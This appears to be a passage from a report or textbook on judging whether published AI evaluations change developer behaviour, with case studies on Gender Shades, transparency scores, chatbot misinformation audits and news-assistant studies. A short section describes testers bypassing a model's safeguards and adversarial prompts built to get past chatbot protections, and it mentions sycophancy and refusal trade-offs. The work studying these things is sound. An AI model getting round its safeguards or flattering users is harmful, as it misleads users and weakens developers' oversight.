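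$$(T_1-T_0)-(C_1-C_0)$$

Suppose the named companies fall from 30% to 10% and the unnamed ones from 28% to 20%. The estimate is then

$$(10-30)-(20-28)=-20+8=-12\text{ points}$$

The named companies improved by 20 points, but the comparison suggests that they would have gained 8 of those points without the study.

Comparing named and unnamed companies gives the correct effect only if both groups would have improved by the same number of points without the study. Nobody can observe that directly, but earlier tests can provide evidence. If the named companies' error rates had already fallen from 40% to 30% in the year before publication while the unnamed companies' rates barely moved, the named companies were probably improving faster for some other reason. The assumption is also doubtful if researchers named those companies because of their bad scores, since regression to the mean would then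 affect the named group more.

The method also assumes that publication doesn't affect the unnamed companies. This is a strong assumption in an industry where companies read the same papers and compete for the same customers. If the unnamed companies made 5 of their 8 points of progress because they read about their rivals' results, they would have improved by only 3 points on their own. The real effect on the named companies is then $-20+3=-17$ points. Spillover of this kind makes the method underestimate the study's effect.

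Anything else that happened only to the named companies will distort the estimate too. For example, the named companies may be larger, and a new law may apply only to large companies. A change in the test is less of a problem if it affects the named companies and the comparison group equally, because it cancels out when the two are compared.

Finally, the two groups should start from similar error rates. If the unnamed companies' error rates had started at 12%, they could not have fallen by 20 points. Analysts can compare percentage reductions instead, but that assumes general progress removes the same share of every company's errors, which may be no more accurate than assuming it lowers every company's error rate by the same number of points.

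### Planning the comparison before publication

Researchers can make all of this easier by planning for a re-test before they publish, and the simplest precaution is to keep some of the test items secret. The hospital's researchers could publish 100 of their questions and hold back another 100 of the same kind. If the assistant failed 35 in each half at first and later fails 6 in each, it has probably learnt to ask for missing facts. If it later fails 1 of the published questions and 30 of the secret ones, the company has probably trained it on the published ones. Researchers can't use secret questions to separate the paper's influence from general progress, however, because a generally better model would improve on both halves.

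To separate the effect of publication from general progress, researchers can also test behaviours that they leave out of the paper. For example, they might find that the assistant gives legal advice without asking which country the user lives in, and not report it. Suppose its failures fall from 35% to 6% on the published drug questions and from 33% to 27% on the unpublished legal ones. General progress should have helped with both, so difference-in-differences estimates the effect of publication as $-29+6=-23$ percentage points. This comparison is within one product, so it also works when there are only a handful of companies. The two behaviours need to be about equally difficult to fix, and the researchers have to measure both before publication.

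Staggered disclosure also relies on timing. Researchers test every company at the start, send the results to half of them in January and the other half in July, and retest all of them at each date. If each group improves shortly after receiving its results, a general trend or a single scandal is unlikely to explain the improvements. The July group also serves as a comparison for the first six months.

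It is better still to choose the order by lot, because then neither the researchers' preferences nor the companies' earlier scores can determine who hears first. But AI has few leading developers. With six companies there are only

$$\binom{6}{3}=20$$

ways to pick three, so even if the three that heard first improved more than all the others, this would happen by luck one time in twenty. Randomising faults instead of companies gives far larger numbers. If the hospital's researchers found 40 kinds of fact that the assistant forgets to ask about, they could report 20 of them at random and re-test all 40 after the next release.

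That design can underestimate a report's effect when the report works better than the researchers had hoped. A good engineer who reads about 20 missing facts will train the assistant to ask about missing facts in general, which also reduces the unreported faults and so shrinks the estimated effect. Concealing a fault that could hurt a child, even for a few months, also raises an ethical problem, so researchers could justify this design only for less serious faults or very short delays.

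### What happened after Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is one of the few audits of commercial AI with a published re-test that included companies the original audit had not named. It tested three systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They were made by Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, a Chinese company that sells its system as Face++. Existing test sets consisted mostly of light-skinned men, so the researchers built a more balanced one, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from more than 1,200 photographs of members of parliament. A dermatologic surgeon helped them sort the faces by skin type. The systems' error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and between 20.8% and 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

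The researchers ran these tests in May 2017. On 19 December they sent all three companies a version of the paper that did not identify them, which gave each some time to react in private. A *New York Times* article made the results and the companies' names public on 9 February 2018, and the researchers presented the results at a conference two weeks later. All three companies released new versions within seven months of the private notice.

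In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on 21 August 2018. They added two companies that the original audit had not covered, Amazon and the small face recognition company Kairos. The table shows error rates in per cent and the number of days from the private notice to a new version.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | All faces, May 2017 | All faces, August 2018 | Days to new version |
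|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 6.2 | 0.5 | 189 |
| Megvii | 34.5 | 4.1 | 9.9 | 1.6 | 190 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 12.1 | 4.4 | 66 |
| Amazon | no test | 31.4 | no test | 8.7 | – |
| Kairos | no test | 22.5 | no test | 6.6 | – |

The three named companies improved greatly, while in August 2018 the unnamed ones had about the same error rates as the named ones had before the audit. Raji and Buolamwini conclude that the audit motivated the named companies to improve. They are probably right in part, but the strength of the evidence varies considerably among the three companies.

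### How well the rivals explain it

Several of the rival explanations fit the evidence badly. The drop is far too large to be chance. If roughly 250 of the photographs show darker-skinned women, an error rate of 34.7% has a standard error of about 3 points, and the companies' error rates fell by 18 to 30 points. Buolamwini and Gebru had picked the companies for reasons such as market share, not bad scores. Raji and Buolamwini used the same photographs and scoring as the original audit, so the test did not change.

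Scoring rules can greatly change a measured error rate. IBM reported that its new system had an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%, whereas the audit counted whichever gender the system rated more likely. But the audit left out photographs in which the system detected no face, so a new version that failed to detect faces in difficult photographs would appear more accurate than it is.

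The companies could not train on the test photographs directly, because the researchers had not shared them with anyone before the re-test. This is a major strength of the study. But the paper gave enough information for a company to build a similar set, as IBM did. A company could therefore have tuned its system to portraits of politicians.

A later test on other photographs makes that less likely. In October 2019, *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested Microsoft, Amazon and a third company, Clarifai, on pictures of 80 celebrities. It measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst of four groups defined by gender and skin type. When the systems classified gender, the gap was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon, but 19.10 for Clarifai, which no public audit of this task had covered. Clarifai's result shows that the new photographs were not simply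 too easy. However, they came from a public dataset, so some companies may have trained on them.

General progress is harder to dismiss. Raji and Buolamwini stress that the largest gains were for darker-skinned women, the group that the audit had highlighted. In points that is true, but this group also had the most room to improve. Lighter-skinned men started with an error rate of at most 0.8%, so their errors could hardly fall at all. In relative terms the pattern almost disappears:

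| Company | Errors removed, darker-skinned women | Errors removed, all faces |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 93% | 92% |
| Megvii | 88% | 84% |
| IBM | 51% | 64% |

A general upgrade that cut every group's error rate by the same proportion would have produced much the same figures for Microsoft and Megvii. IBM's error rate fell by a smaller proportion for darker-skinned women than it did overall.

The speed of the improvement is better evidence. If error rates in this field fell twentyfold in four years, as NIST reported, then at a steady pace the 15 months between the two tests would leave a share of

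$$20^{-15/48}\approx 0.39$$

of the original errors, a reduction of about 61%. Microsoft and Megvii did considerably better than this. IBM did slightly better across all faces, but worse for darker-skinned women. This can only be a rough yardstick, because NIST's figure concerns matching a face to an identity, and guessing gender is a different task.

### The missing baseline

A comparison with the unnamed companies should show how much of this was general progress, but nobody tested them in May 2017, so $C_0$ in the difference-in-differences formula is unknown. Amazon's 31.4% might be a great improvement on the year before or no improvement at all. Raji and Buolamwini say they cannot conclude anything about how fast these companies improved.

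It is still possible to calculate what the baseline would have had to be. For darker-skinned women, the average error rate of the three named companies fell from 30.0% to 7.5%, a drop of 22.5 points. The two unnamed companies averaged 26.9% in August 2018. To have improved by as many points, they would have had to start at

$$26.9+22.5=49.4\%$$

which is almost exactly what a coin toss would achieve. That seems unlikely, although two of the systems in the original audit were nearly that bad for the women with the very darkest skin. If the unnamed companies had started at 30% like the others, the estimated effect would be about −19 points, and if they had started at 40%, about −9 points. The named companies therefore probably did improve more than the unnamed ones, by an amount that nobody can now determine. Whether the audit was the reason depends on the other assumptions of the method.

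The choice of companies weakens the comparison further. Raji and Buolamwini picked Kairos because it had engaged publicly with Gender Shades, including by writing about the audit's findings on its own website. If Kairos improved its system in response to the audit, the comparison understates the audit's effect. They picked Amazon after reports that it was promoting its face recognition to police forces. Amazon may have differed from the named companies in other ways that affected its progress, and because the comparison group has only two companies, an unusual result from either one counts for half of the average.

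Amazon later became an accidental example of staggered disclosure. The 2018 Gender Shades audit had left it out. In August 2018, Amazon's system was 31.4 points less accurate at guessing gender for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men, and Raji and Buolamwini then published this result with Amazon's name on it. By October 2019, its largest gap between groups on the same task was half a point on the celebrity photographs. The two tests used different photographs, so the difference between the gaps does not measure how much the system improved, but improvement after naming is what one would expect if naming a company leads it to fix the problem. Amazon was also under pressure from civil liberties groups and some of its own shareholders at the time. The shareholders' letter cited Gender Shades, so it is difficult to treat the audit and the pressure as separate causes.

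The celebrity test also covered guessing people's ages, which the audits had not targeted. The gap between groups was 29.5 points for Microsoft and 29.1 for Amazon. Clarifai's was only 11.2, mainly because it was poor at guessing ages for nearly everyone. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may motivate companies to fix only the tasks that auditors publicly test. The large gaps at Microsoft and Amazon fit the idea that the audits caused the progress on gender, since a general upgrade should have helped with age too. But age is harder to guess than gender, and without an earlier test nobody knows whether the gaps had been even larger.

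### What the companies knew and when

Process tracing can provide evidence that the error rates can't. For IBM, the public evidence is mixed. A forum post, *IBM Pulls Racially-Biased Facial Recognition Technology*, reproduces a passage saying that IBM's managers replied within a day of receiving the results. The post is a weak source, but other evidence, including IBM's decision to rebuild the benchmark and test its new system on it, confirms that the company took the audit seriously. Buolamwini presented IBM's updated results alongside her own when the study came out.

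However, IBM had started work on its new system about half a year before the researchers contacted it. In MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson, said in February 2018 that the company had been working on the system for roughly eight to nine months, which puts the start around May or June 2017. Puri added that the new model "isn't specifically a response to her paper", though IBM had decided to address her questions directly.

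If Puri's dates are correct, the claim that the audit made IBM start building a better system therefore fails a hoop test. Puri had some reason to say the work began before the audit, because a company looks better if it noticed a problem before its critics did. But IBM could also have earned praise by presenting the new system as a quick response to the study, and Puri did not present it that way. The audit may still have influenced the final months of work, the data IBM added or the timing of the release. IBM's new version came 66 days after the private notice and two weeks after the *New York Times* article, so public naming can have played at most a small part.

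Microsoft took 189 days to announce its new version, long enough to respond to a finding from scratch. It explicitly referred to Gender Shades in the announcement and claimed improvements for the same combinations of gender and skin type that the audit had used. A company that had improved its system for unrelated reasons might well have reported a single accuracy figure. The announcement is therefore fairly good evidence that the study shaped what Microsoft worked on, or at least what it measured. It is weaker evidence than an internal memo would be, because Microsoft also had a reason to show its critics that it had listened.

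Megvii made the largest improvement of the three companies, but there is the least evidence about what caused it, little more than the release dates. When Microsoft announced its update in late June, Fortune (2018) noted that Megvii had not said publicly whether it would improve its system in response to the study. Megvii released its new version one day after Microsoft's. Nobody can retrain and release such a system in a day, so Megvii must have been working on it already, but the dates don't show why. Raji and Buolamwini looked only at blog posts in English and quotations in American media, so they may have missed an explanation in Chinese.

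The subtitle of *Actionable Auditing* refers to the impact of publicly naming biased results, but the study can't isolate that impact because all three companies received a private notice before the public criticism. Raji and Buolamwini plausibly suggest that naming several companies at once would work because when one reacts, its rivals feel pressure to do the same. To test this, researchers would have to notify some companies privately without ever naming them publicly, and see whether they improve less than the companies that were named.

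### From "followed" to "caused"

Writers often use "led to", "prompted" and "in response to" with no more evidence than they would need for "after". An article by the political scientist James Mahoney, whose abstract appears on BetterEvaluation's website, separates three things that process tracing can help establish: that an event took place, that an outcome came later, and that the event caused the outcome. Adding steps between the event and the outcome is useful for evaluation results, because a company can know about a finding without using it, or use it and still make the same decision it would have made without it.

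| Claim | Evidence it needs | Gender Shades |
|---|---|---|
| The change followed the result | Reliable dates for both | Yes, for all three named companies |
| The result reached the company | A reply, a public mention or an internal message from before the decision | Yes for IBM and Microsoft; likely for Megvii, to which the researchers sent the paper |
| The company used the result | A record of what it did with the finding, such as running the test on its own system | Strong for IBM, good for Microsoft, none for Megvii |
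| The result contributed to the change | Signs that it altered the timing, size or content of the work, such as a revised plan | Likely for Microsoft, possible for IBM |
| The result caused the change | Good grounds to think that the change would not otherwise have happened by then or on that scale | Plausible for the group, but the unnamed companies have no baseline |

Dates are usually public, and a company that wants credit will say that it has read a study. The difficult step is going from showing that the company used the study to showing that the study contributed to a change, because this requires some knowledge of what the company would have done otherwise. The most useful document is a dated plan from before the result. If IBM published its plan from the autumn of 2017, readers could compare it with the system that IBM released in February and identify what the audit had added.

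A well-designed comparison can support the claim at the bottom of the table even if nobody knows what happened inside the companies. If researchers publish 20 randomly chosen faults, withhold another 20, and find that the published ones improve far more, the report caused the difference. The comparison can't show who read the report or why they acted on it, which another researcher would want to know before trying the same approach on a different company.

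Other changes that followed Gender Shades are nearer the top of the table. Microsoft announced a committee on AI ethics in March 2018, and IBM published principles on trust and transparency in May. Both came within months of the audit, but large technology companies were facing criticism over AI from many sources that year, so the dates alone are weak evidence of the cause.

IBM's decision in June 2020 to stop selling general face recognition software is harder to attribute. Quartz's *Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program* (2020) describes it as a possible reaction to that summer's protests against racism in the United States, but also traces it partly to the Gender Shades audit. Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to police that same month, more than two years after the audit, so the protests almost certainly explain the timing. The audit may explain why the companies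 and their critics already thought of face recognition as a product that treated Black people unfairly.

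## Why do some published results leave behaviour unchanged?

After the Gender Shades audit, all three companies it named released more accurate systems. Other published results seem to change nothing. When the same fault turns up in the next test, or a score improves one year and falls back the next, critics say that the developer ignored the finding. A bad score alone can't support that claim, because the claim is about what the developer knew and did.

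### What counts as ignoring a result

A developer has ignored a result if four conditions hold:

1. It received the result.
2. It could have acted on it.
3. It gave no reasoned reply.
4. A comparable re-test shows no change.

In the invented hospital case, the company has not ignored the drug-dose paper if nobody there saw it, or if the company answers with a reason that others can check or dispute. For example, it might say that parents abandon the chat when the assistant asks questions, and then get a dose from a worse source. The hospital could ask for the data behind that claim, but it could not check or dispute a statement that the company takes children's safety seriously.

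A re-test is comparable if it uses the same kind of questions, the same scoring and the same product, and has enough questions to detect an improvement. Outsiders often have no such re-test and know only that they looked for a response from the company and didn't find one. That is weak evidence that the company ignored the result, because it may have replied privately or tried a repair that didn't work. Even when a re-test shows no improvement in the score, there can be several explanations besides neglect.

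| Explanation | What it would mean in the hospital case |
|---|---|
| Neglect | The company reads the paper, does nothing, and the assistant fails 70 questions again |
| Failed fix | The company retrains the assistant, which still fails 65 |
| Relapse | One version fails 12 questions and a later one fails 60 |
| Trade-off | The company accepts the failures because users dislike being asked for details |
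| Changed yardstick | The hospital writes harder questions, so the assistant fails 70 although it has improved |

Few groups repeat a public measurement often enough to tell these apart.

### Transparency scores that rose and then fell

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on how much they disclose about their main models. It has 100 one-point indicators, such as whether a company reveals the size of its training data. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) states that the index aims to encourage developers to share more.

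| Edition | Companies scored | Who compiled the information | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six | 41 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 was due in large part to a change of method. In 2023 the researchers relied on public information, but in 2024 they asked companies to report on every indicator. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). This was still a change in behaviour, because anyone could now read the information. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) suggests that the Index, together with other interventions, improves transparency.

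The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the indicators changed too. Only nine stayed the same, while 55 were new and the researchers adapted the other 36 from old ones, making some stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for saying its language model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it deliberately trained for.

The companies also changed. Nine of the 13 had been in the 2024 edition, and they averaged about 49 points in 2025. The four others, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5 and pulled the overall figure down:

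$$\frac{9\times 49.2+4\times 21.5}{13}\approx 40.7$$

Among the eight of nine returning companies whose published figures can be compared with 2024, the average score fell by about 6 points, a third of the headline drop of 17. Meta and Mistral together lost 66 points, more than the combined net loss of all eight, while IBM gained 31 and Writer 16.

Indicators that stayed the same give better evidence of a decline. Wan and colleagues list several cases in which a company stopped disclosing something.

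| Company | Item | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Size of training data | 1.2 trillion tokens | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI | Who provides the computing power | Microsoft Azure | Not disclosed |
| Meta | Training hardware | 16,000 chips of a named type | Type and total hours, but not the number of chips |
| Mistral | Model weights | Published | Not published for its new main model |

AI21 Labs and OpenAI clearly relapsed on these items. Mistral changed its product strategy, which matters more than an omission from a report. Low scores on indicators introduced in 2025 can't show a relapse. For example, no company disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, but the Index had not measured this before.

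The researchers sent all 13 companies their initial scores, and many gave reasons for not disclosing more. Google said that revealing how much computing power it used could help competitors work out its methods, and that no industry standard exists for reporting environmental impact. The concern about competitors is plausible. IBM was willing to publish such figures, but it may have fewer secrets to protect at the frontier. The lack of a standard is a weaker reason, because AI21 Labs had published a range for its energy use in 2024.

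Anthropic gave the same reply for 27 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary and that keeping it private protected its competitive advantage and intellectual property. A reader can't tell from this reply why the same reason applies equally to 27 different items. The 2025 results therefore reflect a change in how companies were measured, some declines, and a trade-off that several companies openly defend, rather than general neglect.

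### Chatbots that stopped refusing to answer

NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods and rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims from the news. It has a commercial interest in the results because developers whose chatbots do badly are potential customers. The form for downloading its reports invites readers to ask about working with the company.

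Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) describes how NewsGuard's staff tested ten chatbots on ten false claims for the August 2025 audit. They put each claim to each chatbot as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a malicious request designed to get around the chatbot's protections. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of responses repeating a falsehood rose from 18% to 35% in a year.

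Over the same year, chatbots went from declining to answer 31% of prompts to declining none. If all the remaining responses corrected the false claim, the overall results are less bad than the title suggests.

| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Corrected the claim | 51% | 65% |

Chatbots refused to answer less often, and gave both more false answers and more correct ones. NewsGuard had earlier counted refusals as failures, along with false answers. In July 2025, *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) still described the audit as measuring how often chatbots repeat false claims or decline to answer. By that measure, failures fell from 49% to 35%.

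Answering more questions explains only part of the rise in falsehoods. Let $A$ be the share of prompts a chatbot answers and $e$ the share of its answers that are false. The share of all prompts that produce a falsehood is then

$$F=A\,e$$

In 2024, $A$ was 69%, so $e$ was 18/69, or about 26%. If the chatbots had answered everything in 2025 with the same error rate, $F$ would have been 26%. The remaining 9 points come from a higher error rate. The rate may have risen because the chatbots got worse at judging sources, because they had previously refused the hardest questions, or because NewsGuard happened to choose more difficult claims.

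NewsGuard calls the change a "structural tradeoff" that came with real-time web search. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) also notes that web access and fewer refusals made the chatbots more useful for some requests. Whether the trade was worthwhile depends on how harmful a false answer is. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, a refusal 0, and a false answer costs $c$ points. Per 100 prompts, the newer chatbots do better when

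$$65-35c>51-18c\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c<\frac{14}{17}\approx 0.82$$

If a false answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, users were slightly better off with the chatbots that refused. A developer that mostly hears complaints about refusals will probably set $c$ too low.

But developers could apparently have reduced refusals without so many falsehoods. Claude repeated false claims in only 10% of its responses and Gemini in 17%, according to Euronews (2025). Perplexity's rate rose from zero in 2024 to 46%. It had corrected every false claim in 2024, according to The Decoder, so the change brought no improvement on this test. NewsGuard did not explain what caused the decline.

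Mistral's chatbot comes closest to looking like neglect, because it repeated falsehoods in response to 11 of 30 prompts (37%) in both years. However, the difference between two samples this small has a 95% margin of error of about 24 points, so the tests could have missed a real improvement of 20 points. The false claims tested also differed between the two years.

It is also unclear whether Mistral knew its score. NewsGuard usually published its audits without identifying each chatbot's results. In June 2025, NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) offered a version with names to people who work at AI companies. NewsGuard published its first public ranking that September (NewsGuard, 2025). Until then, developers could not learn their own chatbots' scores from the public report. Two of the four conditions for saying that a developer ignored a result are therefore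 in doubt.

NewsGuard has since moved to quarterly audits. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at just over 28% for 11 chatbots in January. This may be an improvement, but each edition uses only ten claims. If claims differ in difficulty with a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two editions has a standard error of

$$15\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{10}}\approx 6.7\text{ points}$$

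A 7-point fall could then easily be due to chance. NewsGuard tested the same 11 chatbots again in May, but its public summary of that test gives no rate.

Journalists sometimes wrongly treat such figures as a continuous record. *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (The Next Web, May 2026) said that the results of an older study had "not improved". It supported this with studies that used other methods, and with NewsGuard's 35% from August 2025, although NewsGuard had published the lower January figure three months before the article appeared.

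### Repairs limited to the tested questions

In a different experiment in July 2026, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR wrote two questions about each of 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran. One question was neutral and the other assumed the narrative was true, such as a question asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that six chatbots corrected the falsehood about three-quarters of the time. The chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, while the AI summaries above those results failed more often.

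The experiment had no malicious prompts and used different chatbots, claims and scoring rules, so it is not a re-test of the earlier audits. It is useful here mainly because the companies replied.

| Company | Reply | Change it reported or NPR found |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Disagrees with the method; such queries are rare, and many "failed" responses had useful context and links | Some responses updated |
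| Microsoft | Its responses rely on search results, and users should check the sources | The failed queries no longer produce an AI summary |
| DuckDuckGo | Similar criticism of the method | Says it continuously fixes answers that users flag |
| Meta | Has protections at every stage, and the work will never be done | None named |
| Anthropic | Welcomes independent feedback and keeps improving Claude's responses | None named |
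| OpenAI | Pointed to its written principles on reliable evidence | None named |

Google's reply is open to dispute. Leading questions about propaganda are surely rare among all searches, so the results are weak evidence of average quality. But someone who has just read that Ukraine bombed its own monastery may well ask why it did so, and that person needs the correction most.

Microsoft's response shows how a developer can act on a result without solving the problem. Most of the summaries that its search engine, Bing, produced about false stories had failed to correct them. After NPR shared the failed queries, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. That protects people who type those exact questions, but NPR would have to reword the questions and ask about new stories to find out whether it protects anyone else.

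A broader fix is difficult because chatbots depend on what is available online. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that AI tools give more false information when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, which is common when a story has just broken. They also found that fact-checking articles in the training data may greatly improve responses, but these articles take time to write. Giving the chatbot selected evidence is another partial remedy, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. That study relied on a single fact-checking organisation and mostly on older claims, so the remedy may not work for breaking news.

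### The broadcasters' second round

In February 2025, the BBC published a study of how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. Journalists found significant issues in 51% of the responses. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then helped organise a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), with 22 broadcasters from 18 countries.

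The broadcasters asked 30 core questions chosen from real audience questions. Journalists rated 2,709 responses for accuracy, sourcing, context, opinion presented as fact, and editorial comments added by the assistant. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the responses.

The BBC's own figure fell 14 points, from 51% in its earlier study to 37% in the new round. The 45% is not comparable with the earlier 51% because the larger study covers many more languages and organisations. If each BBC figure is based on about 120 responses (30 questions to four assistants), the drop is a little over two standard errors and probably not just chance. The new round also switched to the free versions of the assistants, which are often weaker, so the switch is more likely to have hidden progress than to have created the appearance of it.

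The EBU writes that AI developers have not prioritised the problem. Its data can't establish that, and the 14-point drop makes complete neglect less likely. The assistants answered the new questions in late May and early June, less than four months after the BBC's first report, so developers had little time to retrain them. The drop could also be due to general progress rather than a response to the BBC.

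The broadcasters aren't neutral either, because they compete with AI assistants for audiences and want regulators to consider how prominently assistants display public broadcasters' content. Their ratings still deserve to be taken seriously, but it makes sense to hear the developers' side before accepting the charge.

Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its responses, while every other assistant had them in less than 25%. The other assistants' results suggest that Google could have done much better with existing methods. But the 72% comes from a single round, so it doesn't show whether Gemini had improved since February.

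Gemini also did second best in NewsGuard's audit two months later. The two studies measure different things. An assistant can reject a false claim and still cite the wrong page for a true one. A manager at Google who saw both results could reasonably conclude that Gemini needed to improve its citations more than its fact-checking, and could also cite whichever study made Gemini look good.

The refusal rate also fell in this study, from 3% to 0.5%, but the BBC's error rate fell too. On ordinary news questions, the assistants seem to have become more willing to answer and somewhat more reliable. The NewsGuard trade-off may therefore be specific to questions about false claims, where refusing is sometimes the safest response.

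### Safeguards that testers can still get around

Tests of safeguards can make a developer look unresponsive even when it has done a lot of work on them. For example, Amazon's bypass of Claude Fable 5's safeguards came after thousands of hours of testing.

If a report records only whether somebody got past the safeguards, the result will be "yes" year after year, even if the safeguards improve. Measuring the effort required can reveal that improvement. If $q$ is again the chance that an attempt succeeds, an attacker needs $1/q$ independent attempts on average. A repair that lowers $q$ from one in two to one in a hundred raises the average from 2 attempts to 100. Attackers can still bypass the repaired version, but they need more time and give the developer's monitoring more chances to detect the attack.

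Making safeguards harder to bypass is only a partial solution, because once somebody finds a reliable bypass, others can copy it with almost no effort. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 targeted only Amazon's technique, so a later bypass by another route would be evidence that the fix was incomplete. To show neglect, critics would need to demonstrate that the same technique still worked, with about the same effort, long after the developer had learned of it.

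### Why developers leave a result alone

Sometimes a result changes nothing because nobody is responsible for the problem. When OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update, no launch rule covered sycophancy. Responsibility can also be unclear when more than one company is involved. A developer that trains its model in another company's data centre may not know how much energy the training used, and one that sells to businesses may not know what those businesses' customers do with the model. The 2025 Transparency Index now gives a point to a developer that says it lacks the information and names the company that has it, so outsiders know whom to ask.

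Some companies don't accept that a test applies to them. Ten of the 23 that Wan and colleagues contacted did not take part. One said it didn't see itself as an AI developer. Another said this kind of transparency was unsuitable for companies that sell to businesses, which is odd because the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on business customers. A third said its team was too busy.

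Tests also become outdated. When the researchers revised the Index, they conceded that some old indicators rewarded useless statements and that others missed newer practices, such as training on text written by AI models. A company may have had good reasons not to pursue those points. Schwartz and colleagues also list obstacles to reproducing a result, including unstable model versions and missing details about the experiment. A developer that can't reproduce a failure on its current model has little information to guide a fix.

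Many companies have reason to publish capability results but not risks, because a good capability score helps to sell a model and a published risk could be used against them in court. Twelve of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Training data is the clearest example of the legal risk of disclosure. Copyright holders are suing several developers, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case, so a company that lists its data sources might be giving evidence to future plaintiffs.

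Competition puts a company at a disadvantage if it is the only one to respond. If one chatbot starts refusing doubtful questions again, its users can switch to another that answers. If one company discloses trade secrets, its rivals can use them without disclosing anything themselves. But competition does not fully determine what companies do. Companies in the same industry scored from 14 to 95 in the Index, which Wan and colleagues take as a sign that transparency depends mostly on the priority each company gives it. Business customers' demand for assurances explains some of the difference, though Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and scored only 39.

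### What makes a response more likely

The best evidence on this question comes from cases where outsiders asked a developer for something specific and then observed its response. The Transparency Index did this in 2025. After companies received the initial scores, they clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators on average, and the average score rose by 9.7 points within weeks. This is stronger evidence than year-to-year changes in scores because the indicators and companies stayed the same. Some of the gain may have come from companies pointing out information the researchers had overlooked.

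The researchers also gave companies an example of a good disclosure for each indicator. IBM copied the format of these examples in almost all its answers, and answers from different companies became more alike. A clear description of a good answer apparently makes it easier to give one.

Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points in 2025, against 25 for those whose reports the researchers compiled. Persuading a company to write a report wouldn't necessarily double its score, because companies that agree to write one are probably more open anyway. On six indicators that the researchers could check from public material, the companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 and the others 3.5. The gap is smaller on these indicators but remains, so willingness to disclose probably explains part of the overall difference.

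Developers also seem more likely to act when they promptly receive failures they can reproduce. OpenAI fixed the flaws that US government testers found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, and Microsoft acted on the queries that NPR sent it. Neither case had a comparison group. The Microsoft case also illustrates the risk that a developer will fix only the examples it receives, so testers should withhold some similar examples for the re-test.

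The evidence that promising a re-test changes developers' behaviour is weaker than one might expect. Companies knew that the Transparency Index would be repeated, and some still disclosed less in 2025. NewsGuard tested chatbots every month, but the share of false answers rose. Repeated tests let outsiders notice a relapse, but they haven't reliably prevented one. According to EBU (2025), the broadcasters want to continue their research on a rolling basis and are also pressing regulators to enforce existing laws.

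Developers can be much more likely to act on a result when someone has the power to compel them. Anthropic considered the bypass of Claude Fable 5 minor, but trained a new classifier within three weeks of the US government's order. One case is not enough to establish how often such pressure works or whether it leads to the right fix.

The European Union's AI Act, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, offers a chance to test this more systematically. Wan and colleagues expect the requirement to raise scores in future editions of the Index. In 2025, companies earned only 15% of the points for the properties of their training data and 25% of the points for data on how people use their models. If the training data score rises sharply while the usage data score, which the summary doesn't cover, stays low, the law will probably be the reason. If both rise equally,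 something else may be responsible.

Other recommendations are still advice. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) recommend identifying the decision a test should inform before writing any questions. In their example, a decision maker must approve or reject an AI system that might help software developers attack the infrastructure they work on. The evaluators first work out who might attack and how, then which abilities the attacker lacks, and finally how much help from the AI system would be dangerous. Since these attackers already work inside the network, testing whether the system can find a way in from outside would be largely wasted effort.

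Gekker and colleagues want thresholds that are reasonably easy to measure, closely tied to the feared attack, and clear enough for experts to agree whether a system has crossed them. Everyone should settle whether a threshold meets these criteria when designing the test.

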